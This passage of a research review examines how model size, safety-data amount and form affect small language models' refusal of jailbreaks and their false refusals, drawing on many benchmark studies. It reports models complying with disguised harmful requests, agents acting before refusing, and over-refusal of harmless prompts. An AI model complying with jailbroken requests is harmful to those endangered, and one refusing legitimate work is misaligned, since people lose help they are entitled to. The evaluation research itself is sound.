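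where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are opposite. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average.

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated with capability, so a developer could raise them just by building a more capable model. Calibration correlated with capability only weakly, but that result depends on the measure used, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy and so tends to improve with capability.

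The 2024 results are now mostly out of date, but the method's limits still apply. With 26 models, two unrelated rankings will give a correlation beyond ±0.39 about one time in 20. Capability also isn't the same as size. Llama 3 8B had a capability score of 1.10, compared with 0.54 for the much larger Falcon 40B and −1.86 for the similarly sized Llama 2 7B. A safety benchmark whose scores correlate with capability may therefore reflect better training more than extra parameters.

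### How a trend inside families can vanish across them

Wang and colleagues found little effect of size in the largest survey of small models, which covered 63 models from 15 families. Twenty-four models (38.1%) carried out more than half of the plainly worded harmful requests, and 30 (47.6%) had an average unsafe answer rate above 40% when the requests came with jailbreaks. The researchers conclude that training data and methods matter a great deal and that size has "little correlation" with vulnerability, although their abstract lists size among four key factors.

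Differences between model families were large. Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma models resisted attacks fairly well, but many others did not. Models with only supervised fine-tuning were usually 10% to 40% more robust than versions trained with direct preference optimization, contrary to what Wang and colleagues expected. *Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025), a separate study of 13 small models, also found that most were susceptible to jailbreaks and that some failed even on plain harmful requests.

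Size can have a strong effect within each model family even if the correlation across many families is weak. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one each release three models.

| Size | Developer | Unsafe answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | Careful | 12% |
| 2B | Careless | 70% |
| 3B | Careful | 9% |
| 4B | Careless | 60% |
| 7B | Careful | 6% |
| 8B | Careless | 50% |

Within each family, larger models are always safer, so the Spearman correlation between size and safety is 1. Across all six models the correlation is only 0.2, because safety differs much more between the developers than between sizes. Combining the families could also create a size trend that neither has, if the careful developer sold only large models and the careless one only small ones.

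This problem could easily affect the 63-model survey. Its models go back to early 2023 and include Databricks' Dolly, which the survey lists as simply fine-tuned, alongside later models whose developers put far more work into safety. The survey also contained at least one strong trend within a model family. According to the literature review in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, a 1.6-billion-parameter model in the survey was about four times as easy to attack with plain requests as its 12-billion-parameter relative.

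### The same requests at different sizes

Anidipta Pal, the independent researcher who wrote that review, also ran an experiment, published in November 2026. Pal sent 400 harmful requests to 12 models, first in plain words and then disguised with published jailbreak prompts. The table shows the unsafe answer rates for eight of them.

| Model | Plain requests | Disguised requests | Rise in points | Log-odds shift |
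|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 59.0 | 2.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 42.4 | 2.39 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 10.8 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 49.6 | 2.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 43.2 | 2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 14.0 | 1.79 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.8% | 65.2% | 48.4 | 2.23 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 4.8% | 25.4% | 20.6 | 1.91 |

In both the Qwen and Llama families, larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to both plain and disguised requests. The margin of error is at most five points, so the larger gaps can't be due to chance in the choice of requests. The main exception to the size trend is Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which gave unsafe answers to disguised requests less than half as often as Llama 3.2 3B and half as often as Qwen2.5-7B.

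Safety rank follows size rank fairly well among the six small models, although Pal concludes that parameter count is a weak guide to safety. The Spearman correlation between size and safety is 0.94 on disguised requests, where only Phi and Qwen2.5-7B swap places in the size order, and 0.71 on plain requests. These numbers are rough with only six models, but they fit a finding that Pal attributes to Yi and colleagues, that safety follows size more closely under jailbreaks than under direct requests. A rank correlation also doesn't show how large an exception is. Choosing Phi over the slightly smaller Llama would halve the rate of unsafe answers to disguised requests, which a ranking by size would not predict.

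#### Why percentage points exaggerate the difference

Disguising the requests raised the unsafe answer rate by 59.0 points for the smallest Qwen and by 10.8 for the largest. The two models started from different rates, and an equally effective jailbreak changes a rate near 50% much more than a rate near zero. The gap therefore doesn't show that jailbreaks are more than five times as effective against the small model.

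Log-odds correct for this. The odds of an unsafe answer are p/(1 − p), where p is the unsafe answer rate, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For the smallest model, the shift from plain to disguised requests is

ln(0.708/0.292) − ln(0.118/0.882) = 0.89 − (−2.01) = 2.90

and for the largest it is

ln(0.126/0.874) − ln(0.018/0.982) = −1.94 − (−4.00) = 2.06

The disguises multiplied the odds of an unsafe answer by about 18 for the smallest model and about 8 for the largest. If the smallest model's log-odds had risen by only 2.06, as the largest model's did, its rate would have gone from 11.8% to about 51%, a rise of 39 points. Most of the smallest model's 59-point rise therefore comes from its higher starting rate.

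Across all 12 models, the average shift was 2.33 for the small ones and 2.00 for the large ones. Even this difference may come from errors by the judge. An unsafe answer rate of 1.8% is about seven replies out of 400, so if the judge wrongly labels 1% of safe replies as unsafe, around four of the seven are errors. When Pal assumed that error rate and that the judge correctly labels 90% of unsafe replies, the averages became 2.59 and 2.56.

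Even so, the smallest Qwen's odds of an unsafe answer were about 7 times the largest one's on plain requests and about 17 times on disguised ones. The log-odds show only that jailbreaks greatly raise the odds of an unsafe answer for models of every size, perhaps by about the same factor. Percentage points are still more useful to a company choosing a model, because 71 unsafe answers in 100 attempts do more damage than 13.

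### What else changed along with size

Pal's models differed in how they were run as well as in size. Those below 8 billion parameters ran locally, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, while the larger ones ran on hosted services. For Qwen, the rate on disguised requests fell by about 20 points from 0.5B to 7B, a 14-fold increase in size. It fell by another 39 points from 7B to 72B, a tenfold increase, but this step also involved the switch from local to hosted models. Earlier research found that 4-bit compression usually has only a mild effect on refusal, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Pal didn't run the same model both ways, which would have tested this.

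Phi always chose the most likely token, while the small Qwen and Llama models sampled tokens according to their probabilities, which may account for some of Phi's advantage. The Llama comparison mixes two generations, and Meta made the small versions by pruning and distillation. Developers may also use different mixes of safety data for models of different sizes.

A hosted model's refusal rate may also include requests blocked by the provider's filters. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separated these blocks from the model's own refusals for Claude Opus 5, using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The provider's classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so almost three-quarters of the apparent false refusals came from the filter. If filters also block many harmful requests, a comparison between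 a hosted large model and a small model without filters partly measures the filter.

The judge was least reliable on the models with the most unsafe answers. One person rechecked about 80 replies per model, and Pal measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.71 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-72B. Given the models' unsafe answer rates, those values imply that the judge and the person disagreed on more than one reply in ten for the smallest model and one or two in a hundred for the largest. Across the 12 models, kappa fell as the unsafe answer rate rose (a correlation of −0.96). Kappa doesn't show whether the judge made the weak models look safer or less safe than they were.

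### Replies that neither refuse nor comply

Small models' replies are hard to judge partly because many replies are confused. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer in 31.1% of its replies to disguised requests. The share was 24.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, 12.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.4% for Qwen2.5-72B.

These confused replies shouldn't count as caution, because a model that fails to understand a request may well carry it out when it is worded more simply. They also overlap with the unsafe replies, because the judge sometimes counted a garbled reply with harmful fragments as unsafe. For the 0.5B model, the confused and unsafe rates add up to 101.9%. Depending on the overlap, it clearly refused at most 29% of the disguised requests, and possibly almost none. The 72B model clearly refused 86% or 87%.

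As a stress test, Pal assumed that every confused reply had been wrongly counted as unsafe, and subtracted each model's share of such replies from its unsafe answer rate. The small models other than Phi still averaged about 40%, compared with 16% for the large ones. Phi fell to 16.2%, close to Llama 3.1 70B at 15.3%.

The same test makes the trend among small models disappear. Qwen2.5-0.5B drops to 39.7% and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.9%, and the five models other than Phi range from 36.4% to 43.6% with no consistent ordering by size. The subtraction is deliberately extreme, and some confused replies surely did contain harmful help. Still, the evidence that a 7B model is safer than a 0.5B one depends on how the judge scores nonsense, but the gap between small and large models does not. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues, who surveyed models of up to 7 billion parameters, saw so little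 effect of size.

Phi's internal activations may explain its results. In 120 paired examples, Pal measured how far apart a model's activations were when it refused and when it complied, using Cohen's d, the distance between two groups' averages in standard deviations. For Phi, this fell from 6.78 on plain requests to 3.97 on disguised ones, which still leaves the two groups well apart. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, it fell from 1.58 to 0.36, which leaves almost no internal distinction between refusing and complying. But Phi is nearly eight times as large, and the smaller model's labels are unreliable because so many of its replies were confused. Comparing Phi with Llama 3.2 3B would be more informative.

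#### Refusals that still give help

A reply can also look like a refusal and still be harmful. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested five sizes of Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 family on plainly harmful prompts. A second classifier checked whether the models' original replies were harmful.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Original replies still read as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 445 | 24.1% |
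| Qwen3.5-2B | 596 | 3.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 619 | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 620 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 623 | 0.0% |

The smallest model refused far fewer prompts than the others, and the second classifier still labeled almost a quarter of its replies harmful. Some of these replies may begin with an apology and then provide the help anyway, though the classifier could also make more mistakes on a weak model's writing. Either way, checking only for refusals would overrate the smallest model.

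In this family, nearly all the improvement comes between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. This is consistent with the earlier finding that Llama 3.2 3B refused plain harmful requests about as often as Llama 3.1 8B. A well-trained model with a few billion parameters seems to have little room to improve on plain requests, and only disguised or borderline ones can distinguish it from a larger model.

Judges also need to distinguish unwillingness from inability. A model may decline to send an email, for example, only because it can't. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines because the action is harmful or disallowed. A model that lacks the right tool might still explain how to carry out the action. This distinction matters more for small models because they can do less.

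The wording of a refusal is even less informative for agents, because they act as well as write. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a December test by the evaluation company Arena of 15 open-weight models, not specifically small ones. Each model received each of 735 dangerous requests five times in an isolated environment. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% to 44.2%. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after it had already taken an action.

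On average, models carried out 28.8% of requests in at least one of five attempts. The least safe model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, carried out 68.3%. If each of its attempts had independently had a 44.2% chance of success, it would have carried out about 95%. Instead, its compliance was concentrated on particular requests, and it kept refusing others. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish a model that sometimes complies with any request from one that always complies with certain requests.

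### One recipe at three sizes

The best way to isolate the effect of size is to train models of different sizes in the same way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) did this with base models from DataDecide, a public collection that includes several sizes pretrained on the same data mixtures. The study used three pretraining runs each at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. Each of the nine base models went through the same instruction tuning and preference training, including the same safety data, four times with the examples in a different order, which produced 12 finished models per size.

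Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 disguised harmful requests. The researchers discarded replies that were repetitive or echoed the prompt, then measured each model's "vulnerability", the share of the remaining replies that were not refusals. Mean vulnerability fell from 0.784 at 150 million parameters to 0.703 at 300 million and 0.491 at 1 billion.

This is the strongest evidence that size itself improves refusal. The models all come from one family and had the same kind of data, the same safety training and the same judge, so differences between developers can't obscure the trend. Vulnerability fell by about 0.43 log-odds from the smallest size to the middle one and by 0.90 from the middle to the largest, which is roughly half a unit per doubling of size at both steps.

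A reply that isn't a refusal may still contain no usable help, especially from a model with 150 million parameters, so the averages may overstate how dangerous the smallest models are. The averages also cover only harmful requests. If the larger models refused more harmless requests as well, part of their advantage would be general reluctance instead of better judgment. The models may also differ in more than size, because researchers who build such collections often pretrain smaller models on less text. All the models are at the bottom of the size range, so the trend may not continue from 1 billion parameters to 8 billion.

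#### How much depends on luck

Chang and colleagues also trained 150 models with 1 billion parameters, using 25 pretraining mixtures and the same safety training. The choice of mixture explained 49% of the variance in how often the models failed, differences between pretraining runs on the same mixture explained 32%, and the order of the examples in later training explained 19%. These shares are uncertain (the first could be anywhere from 12% to 70%), but they imply that models of equal size with identical safety data can differ because of their pretraining data or chance.

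Chance has an even larger effect on which jailbreaks succeed. Non-refusal rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, at 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, at 0.779, between models from runs on different data. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from one pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data.

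Most comparisons of small and large models use a single released version of each, and some use only a few jailbreaks. If a test leaves out the jailbreaks that work on the larger model, that model could look safer than its smaller relative. Pal used large collections of jailbreak prompts, which reduces this risk, but tested only one version of each model. Wang and colleagues used only eight jailbreak methods and five questions per category of risk. In their survey, one 2-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with 80% of requests about illegal activity but 20% of those involving hate speech. With so few questions, the rates for single categories are imprecise.

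### Different attacks and different tests

The effect of size may also depend on the type of attack. According to Pal's review, one study of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 found that an automatically optimized attack succeeded about 33% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters and 55% at 32 billion, the reverse of Pal's trend. This may be because optimized attacks adapt to each model, whereas Pal used fixed prompts, but the distilled models also differ in their base models and in how much safety training those had received. The HarmBench study found no effect of size within model families, but its smallest models had 7 billion parameters, so it left out the sizes where Pal found the most unsafe answers.

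Refusal also depends on the subject of the request. Qwen2.5-0.5B gave unsafe answers to 88.3% of disguised requests about cybercrime, compared with 54.4% of those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 10 of the 12 models, both cybercrime and fraud had higher rates of unsafe answers than either misinformation or weapons. Arena also found more compliance with fraud requests (18.9%) than with cyberattack requests (11.6%). Developers may include more safety examples about weapons, or weapons requests may be more obviously harmful, or perhaps both. A small model will look safer on a benchmark with many weapons requests than on one made up mostly of fraud requests.

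Even two results from the same benchmark may not be comparable. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, one widely used leaderboard sends the benchmark's 400 harmful requests directly and grades the replies with its own classifier, while the original evaluation applies 16 attack methods to the requests and uses a different classifier. A small model could therefore have a low unsafe answer rate on one version and a high rate on the other. The page also marks the direct version as saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate the best models well.

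### Refusal plotted against intelligence

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the company's Safety Index, which combines five evaluations, on December 1. Like Ren and colleagues, it compares safety with a single capability score, plotting both the index and the refusal rate against the company's Intelligence Index. A separate ranking covers open-weight models and is more relevant to small ones.

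Any trend in these plots would need careful reading, because the company runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers but tests closed models through their developers' own services. This realistically simulates a motivated attacker, but if large closed models refuse more than small open ones, filters could be the reason. Comparing several sizes of one open family would avoid that problem.

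The Safety Index gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones. In the earlier example, new training data cut a model's unsafe answer rate from 30% to 10% and raised its false refusal rate from 5% to 25%. If the score were a simple weighted average that gave refusing harmful requests twice the weight, it would rise from about 78 to 85, even though the model might only have become more reluctant to answer. That weighting is defensible for the severe harms the index covers, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. One of the index's five evaluations builds on FORTRESS. On the public FORTRESS leaderboard, Scale Labs ranks models by the risk of their answers and lists their false refusal rates separately.

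The index also covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out areas such as data privacy, where the right answer depends heavily on context. Under the capability view, size should help most with these context-dependent requests, so it would not be strong evidence against that view if refusal on the index stayed flat as intelligence rose.

The capability score isn't entirely separate from caution either. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that 5% of the current Intelligence Index score comes from avoiding wrong answers when a model doesn't know. Two otherwise equal models that were 60 points apart on that part would differ by three points overall, more than the one-point gap between the top two models at the index's launch in October. If models that abstain more also refuse more, this could create a slight correlation between intelligence and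 refusal, but a 5% weight couldn't produce a strong one.

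## Whether safety data should grow separately from capability data

After identical safety training, models of 1 billion parameters refused harmful requests more often than models of 150 or 300 million. A developer might therefore give a small model more safety data, the training examples meant to teach caution. Developers also keep adding capability data, the examples meant to teach skill and helpfulness, so a fixed set of safety examples becomes a shrinking share of the training data. Whether this matters depends on how a model learns from the mixture. Nearly all the evidence is about refusal, not calibration or abstention.

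### Three rules

Suppose a developer trains a model on H helpful examples and S safety examples. The safety share is s = S / (S + H).

The simplest rule is to use a fixed number of safety examples. A set of 1,000 makes up 9% of the data when there are 10,000 helpful examples, but only 0.1% when there are a million.

Another rule keeps safety examples at a fixed share s of the combined data, so a developer with H helpful examples needs S = sH / (1 − s) safety examples. To stay at about 9%, or one example in 11, a developer with a million helpful examples would need 100,000 safety examples.

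A size-dependent rule gives smaller models a larger share of safety data. The table uses invented shares of 20% for a small model and 5% for a large one.

| Helpful examples | Fixed number | Fixed share (9%) | Small model (20%) | Large model (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 526 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 52,632 |

The rules give similar results for a small dataset but very different ones for a large dataset. For a small model with a million helpful examples, the results differ by a factor of 250.

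When safety data is diluted, the model still sees each safety example once per pass through the training data, but with more other material in between. If each update uses 32 examples, a 9% share puts about three safety examples in every update, while a 0.1% share puts one in every 31 updates. Whether this weakens refusal depends on whether the helpful examples conflict with the safety examples. A soup recipe doesn't train the model to help with a bomb. An answer about how to kill a frozen computer process might conflict with a refusal if the model can't distinguish killing a process from killing a person.

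### Raising the share in Llama 2

In 2023, Meta tested how the amount of safety data affected Llama 2. It used the same set of about 900,000 helpful examples each time and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a set of about 100,000 safety examples. The smallest addition was about 1,000 examples, or 0.1% of the mix, and the largest was about 100,000, or 10%.

As the safety data grew, a reward model gave the answers to risky prompts much higher safety scores, and the worst answers gradually disappeared. Average helpfulness stayed the same, which Meta attributed to the large amount of helpful data.

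However, false refusals rose. They occurred on only about 0.05% of ordinary requests even with all the safety data, but were much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had written to look suspicious, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a kind of candy.

Meta also published replies to a request for comedy roast jokes. The versions trained with up to about 10,000 safety examples wrote the jokes. The version with 25,000 objected, then offered milder ones, and those with 50,000 or more declined. The safety score rose from 0.18 to 0.91 between 10,000 and 25,000 examples. A single request proves little, but here 1,000 safety examples among 900,000 training examples hardly changed the model's behavior.

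This experiment can't separate the fixed-number rule from the fixed-share rule. Because the helpful data stayed constant, the number of safety examples and their share rose together.

### More safety data for smaller models

The main evidence that the share of safety data should depend on model size comes from Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Meta tried many mixes of safety and helpfulness data on the 8B and 70B models and measured unsafe answers and false refusals for each. The 8B model needed a higher proportion of safety data to become about as safe as the 70B, and it had a worse trade-off between unsafe answers and false refusals. Meta attributed this to larger models being better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. It also used different safety mixes for different model sizes in preference training.

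A simple model of confusion can produce both findings. Suppose a language model can't tell a fraction c of harmful requests from harmless look-alikes, confuses the same fraction of the look-alikes, and handles everything else correctly. Among the training examples that it confuses, a fraction r are refusals. The cross-entropy loss is then lowest when the model refuses all such requests with probability r, so

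unsafe answer rate = c(1 − r)

false refusal rate = c · r

The unsafe answer rate and the false refusal rate add up to c, whatever the data mix. Suppose the developer wants an unsafe answer rate of 5%. If c is 10%, r must be 50%, or one refusal for every harmless answer, and the false refusal rate is also 5%. If c is 30%, r must be 83%, or five refusals for every harmless answer, and the false refusal rate rises to 25%. A model that confuses more requests therefore needs a larger share of safety data and still has a higher false refusal rate.

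In this simplified picture, the ratio of refusals to answers for similar-looking requests matters, but the total amount of helpful data does not. Adding a million coding examples therefore wouldn't require more safety data unless they made the model forget what it had learned.

Meta compared only two model sizes, on internal tests that outsiders can't reproduce, and gave no formula for the right proportion of safety data. The result also doesn't show how much more safety data a 1B model would need than an 8B one.

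A more recent comparison includes a smaller model. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models with DPO on the same 5,406 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The table shows false refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts and unsafe answers under refusal suppression, a jailbreak that steers the model away from the usual wording of a refusal.

| Model | Unsafe answers, before | Unsafe answers, after | False refusals, before | False refusals, after |
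|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9% | 0.3% | 47.6% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.7% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.2% |

The smallest model became almost perfectly safe on this test, but it refused more than two-thirds of the harmless prompts. The other two models improved with little change in false refusals. This supports Meta's finding that small models are worse at balancing safety with false refusals, though the 1.5B model already refused nearly half of the harmless prompts before the extra training.

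This result doesn't support training the 1.5B model on more refusals. The model had almost no room to improve on this jailbreak, and it more obviously needed examples of harmless requests that it should answer. Recommending more safety data for small models could therefore be poor advice unless the data includes such examples.

### Whether a thousand examples are enough

The best case for a fixed number of safety examples comes from experiments in which safety stops improving as more are added. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 52,000 general instructions, then trained it on different numbers of safety examples from the TRIDENT-Edge dataset.

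| Safety examples | Unsafe answers | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.85% | 12.0% |
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |

The number of unsafe answers levels off near 1,000 training examples. The reported rates on 2,000 harmful test prompts work out to 55 unsafe answers with 600 training examples, 20 with 1,000 and 14 with 1,800. The drop from 20 to 14 could easily be chance. But the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training examples, which made the test easy and left little room for further improvement.

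Li and colleagues also compared random samples of 2,400 examples with the full datasets, using tests from other sources. For the Llama model, going from 2,400 to about 19,000 TRIDENT-Edge examples lowered the rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks on the S-Eval benchmark only from 8.1% to 7.3%. Going from 2,400 to 262,000 examples from the WildJailbreak dataset lowered the rate from 32.1% to 23.3% on S-Eval and from 33.1% to 14.9% on SALAD-Bench.

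The results differed for Qwen3.5-9B. The full TRIDENT-Edge set lowered the S-Eval rate from 13.4% to 8.8%, while the full WildJailbreak set slightly raised the SALAD-Bench rate, from 10.7% to 12.3%. The point where extra data stops helping therefore depends on the dataset, model and test, and 1,000 examples is not a general threshold.

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) took a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples. They concluded that a similar number, about 1,000, was enough for strong safety. Training on 1,000 examples instead of 100 greatly reduced unsafe answers and slightly increased false refusals.

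Those examples had limited variety for their number, because the researchers built them from only 200 harmful questions, each combined with 20 jailbreak templates. The safety test was also small. It used 50 harmful requests, sent plainly and under two kinds of attack, so one changed answer moves the rate for an attack by two percentage points.

In both studies, safety training was a separate stage after the model had learned other skills. Nearly all the data in that stage was safety data, whether there were 600 examples or 2,000. The experiments therefore show how many safety examples a model needs in a separate final stage, but not whether 1,000 would be enough when mixed with a million helpful ones.

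#### A small model that keeps improving

Guan and colleagues found no leveling off near 1,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained the model with DPO on up to 63,094 pairs from a public preference dataset. Separately, they trained it on the filtered pairs from the earlier comparison, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. The table shows unsafe answers under refusal suppression.

| Training pairs | Original data | Filtered data |
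|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | 31.4% | 24.0% |
| 2,000 | 26.3% | 12.8% |
| 5,000 (5,406 for filtered data) | 25.0% | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 16.3% | – |
| 63,094 | 9.9% | – |

Training on 100 pairs left the rate essentially unchanged from the untrained model's 34.9%. With unfiltered data, the model was still improving at 63,094 pairs. Filtered data worked far better, with 5,406 pairs outperforming more than 11 times as many unfiltered ones.

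Part of this trend may come from the amount of training rather than the amount of data. Each update averaged over 256 pairs and each run made two passes, so 1,000 pairs gave the model only about eight updates, while 63,094 gave it almost 500. More passes over the same 1,000 pairs might have lowered the rate further. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't hold computation constant. But the number of updates can't explain the filtered data's advantage, because its 5,406 pairs gave the model only about 42 updates.

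### The form of the examples

Adding safety examples can also make a model worse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each training refusal into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason for refusing. They trained base models on the statement alone, the reason alone or both.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered XSTest's harmless prompts after training. The judge counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal.

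| Safety examples | Statement only | Reason only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 70% | 35% |

With bare refusals, increasing the training data from 256 to 2,048 examples cut the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 48% to 16%. The extra data barely reduced the share of plain harmful requests that it carried out, which was already only 2% to 3% with 256 examples. With reasons alone, the model kept answering about 70% of harmless requests, and with 2,048 examples it carried out at most 2% of harmful ones.

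The contrast was weaker in other models. With bare refusals, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 56% to 41% for Mistral 7B, from 50% to 40% for Gemma 2 9B and from 31% to 20% for Qwen2.5-7B. With reasons alone, it fell from 65% to 54% for Qwen and from 68% to 60% for Gemma. Reasons still gave better results than bare refusals at every amount of data.

The main experiments also included 1,024 general instructions. If Kim and Kim kept that number fixed as the safety data grew, the safety share of the training data rose from 20% to 67%. The damage from bare refusals could then come from their number, their share or both.

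#### Why a stock phrase does damage

A model that learns to answer every harmful request with the same opening can link that opening to alarming words rather than to the request's meaning. After training on statements and reasons together, Llama refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. Trained on reasons alone, it explained how but still warned against blowing up a house.

When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, the share of harmless XSTest prompts that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase isn't a refusal. Llama answered 55% of the prompts with 15 different refusal statements, compared with 39% with the original single statement. Repetition therefore seems to cause much of the failure to answer harmless prompts.

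In another experiment, the researchers added the refusal statement only to training examples that contained a particular word, such as "steal". Llama answered 52% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 64% with reasons alone. It answered 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts with reasons that named the requested action and 66% with generic reasons, but the specific reasons also led it to carry out a slightly larger number of harmful requests.

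The form of the examples also mattered more than model size. Kim and Kim repeated the basic experiment with models from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Replacing statements with reasons raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered from 36% to 72% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 53% to 79% for Qwen2.5-72B. With reasons alone, the 3B model was 7 points behind the 72B model, and the 7B model did worse than the 3B. The larger models carried out somewhat fewer harmful requests on one test. These requests were plain, so the experiment doesn't rule out a greater need for safety data against jailbreaks.

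#### What reasoning models learn from

The form of the safety data also made a large difference for reasoning models. Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained their 7B model on 1,000 safety examples in several forms, along with 100 harmless ones. Before this training, the model gave unsafe answers to 63.3% of requests, averaged over plain requests and the two attacks. The rate fell to 38.0% after training on R1's ordinary reasoning and safe answers, and to 7.3% with short reasoning from GPT-4o. Training on bare refusals without reasoning left it at 63.3%.

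R1's ordinary answers worked poorly partly because of what the researchers call weak vacillation. The reasoning rejects the harmful request but considers going along with harmless-looking parts of the jailbreak, such as playing a role the user assigns. In sets of 250 examples, removing all the other risky patterns left the unsafe answer rate at 45%. Removing weak vacillation as well cut it to 21%. A safety filter had missed these examples because none was harmful in itself.

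Bare refusals did work on a larger model, Qwen3-14B, cutting its average unsafe answer rate from 60.0% to 1.3%. Size may not explain the difference, because the models also had different earlier training, but 1,000 examples that are enough for one model can evidently be useless for another.

#### Harmless look-alikes

Developers can limit false refusals by including in the training data harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. Li and colleagues trained their Llama model on 2,400 examples of three kinds and averaged the results over several tests.

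| Training data | Unsafe answers | False refusals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 2.1% | 56.5% | 58.6% |
| Harmless look-alikes only | 27.4% | 18.1% | 45.5% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% | 32.1% |

The total number of examples was the same each time. Mixing the two kinds gave the lowest sum of errors, which is evidence of better refusal judgment.

Adding even a few harmless examples to the training data can reduce how often a model refuses harmless requests. The 7B model that Zhang, Loye and colleagues studied refused up to 54.7% of harmless test prompts. With 100 harmless requests added to its training data, it refused 12% or less, while the average rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.3–2.0% to 4.0–7.3%.

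The choice of harmful requests for safety training also matters. Li and colleagues picked 1,200 examples to activate as many different safety-related features inside a model as possible, relative to the examples' length. Training on these instead of a random sample of the same size cut unsafe answers to SALAD-Bench jailbreaks from 19.7% to 10.0%. A short question about fraud and legal loopholes covers more kinds of risk than a 200-word request that repeats one theme.

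Meta concluded from its Llama 3 experiments that the quality of safety data matters more than its quantity. A rule that only counts examples doesn't distinguish a varied set from a repetitive one of the same size.

### How the results fit together

The results seem to disagree mostly because they come from different situations, and additional data has more room to help on a harder test. On plain harmful requests, 256 examples were enough for Kim and Kim's models. On prompts from the same source as the training data, improvement stopped near 1,000 examples. On a jailbreak, a 1.5B model was still improving after 63,000 pairs of mixed quality.

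The amount of safety data needed also depends on how many false refusals a developer will accept. A few hundred refusals without explanations can make a model look very safe if the developer sets no limit on false refusals. Limiting them also takes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and refusals that give informative reasons, and a small model may need more of both. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Bianchi and colleagues that false refusals increase when training includes more than about 2,000 safety examples. That data contained no harmless look-alikes, so the finding may not apply to a balanced set.

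Later training can also weaken a model's safety. Guan and colleagues fine-tuned their three safety-trained models on 20,000 harmless instructions. Under refusal suppression, unsafe answers then rose from 0.3% to 17.0% for the 1.5B model, from zero to 14.7% for the 8B and from 4.8% to 13.1% for the 14B. On AIM, a role-play jailbreak, they rose from 1.3% to 41.0% for the 1.5B, from zero to 2.9% for the 8B and from 6.7% to 86.9% for the 14B. The 14B model's rate rose the most on AIM, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

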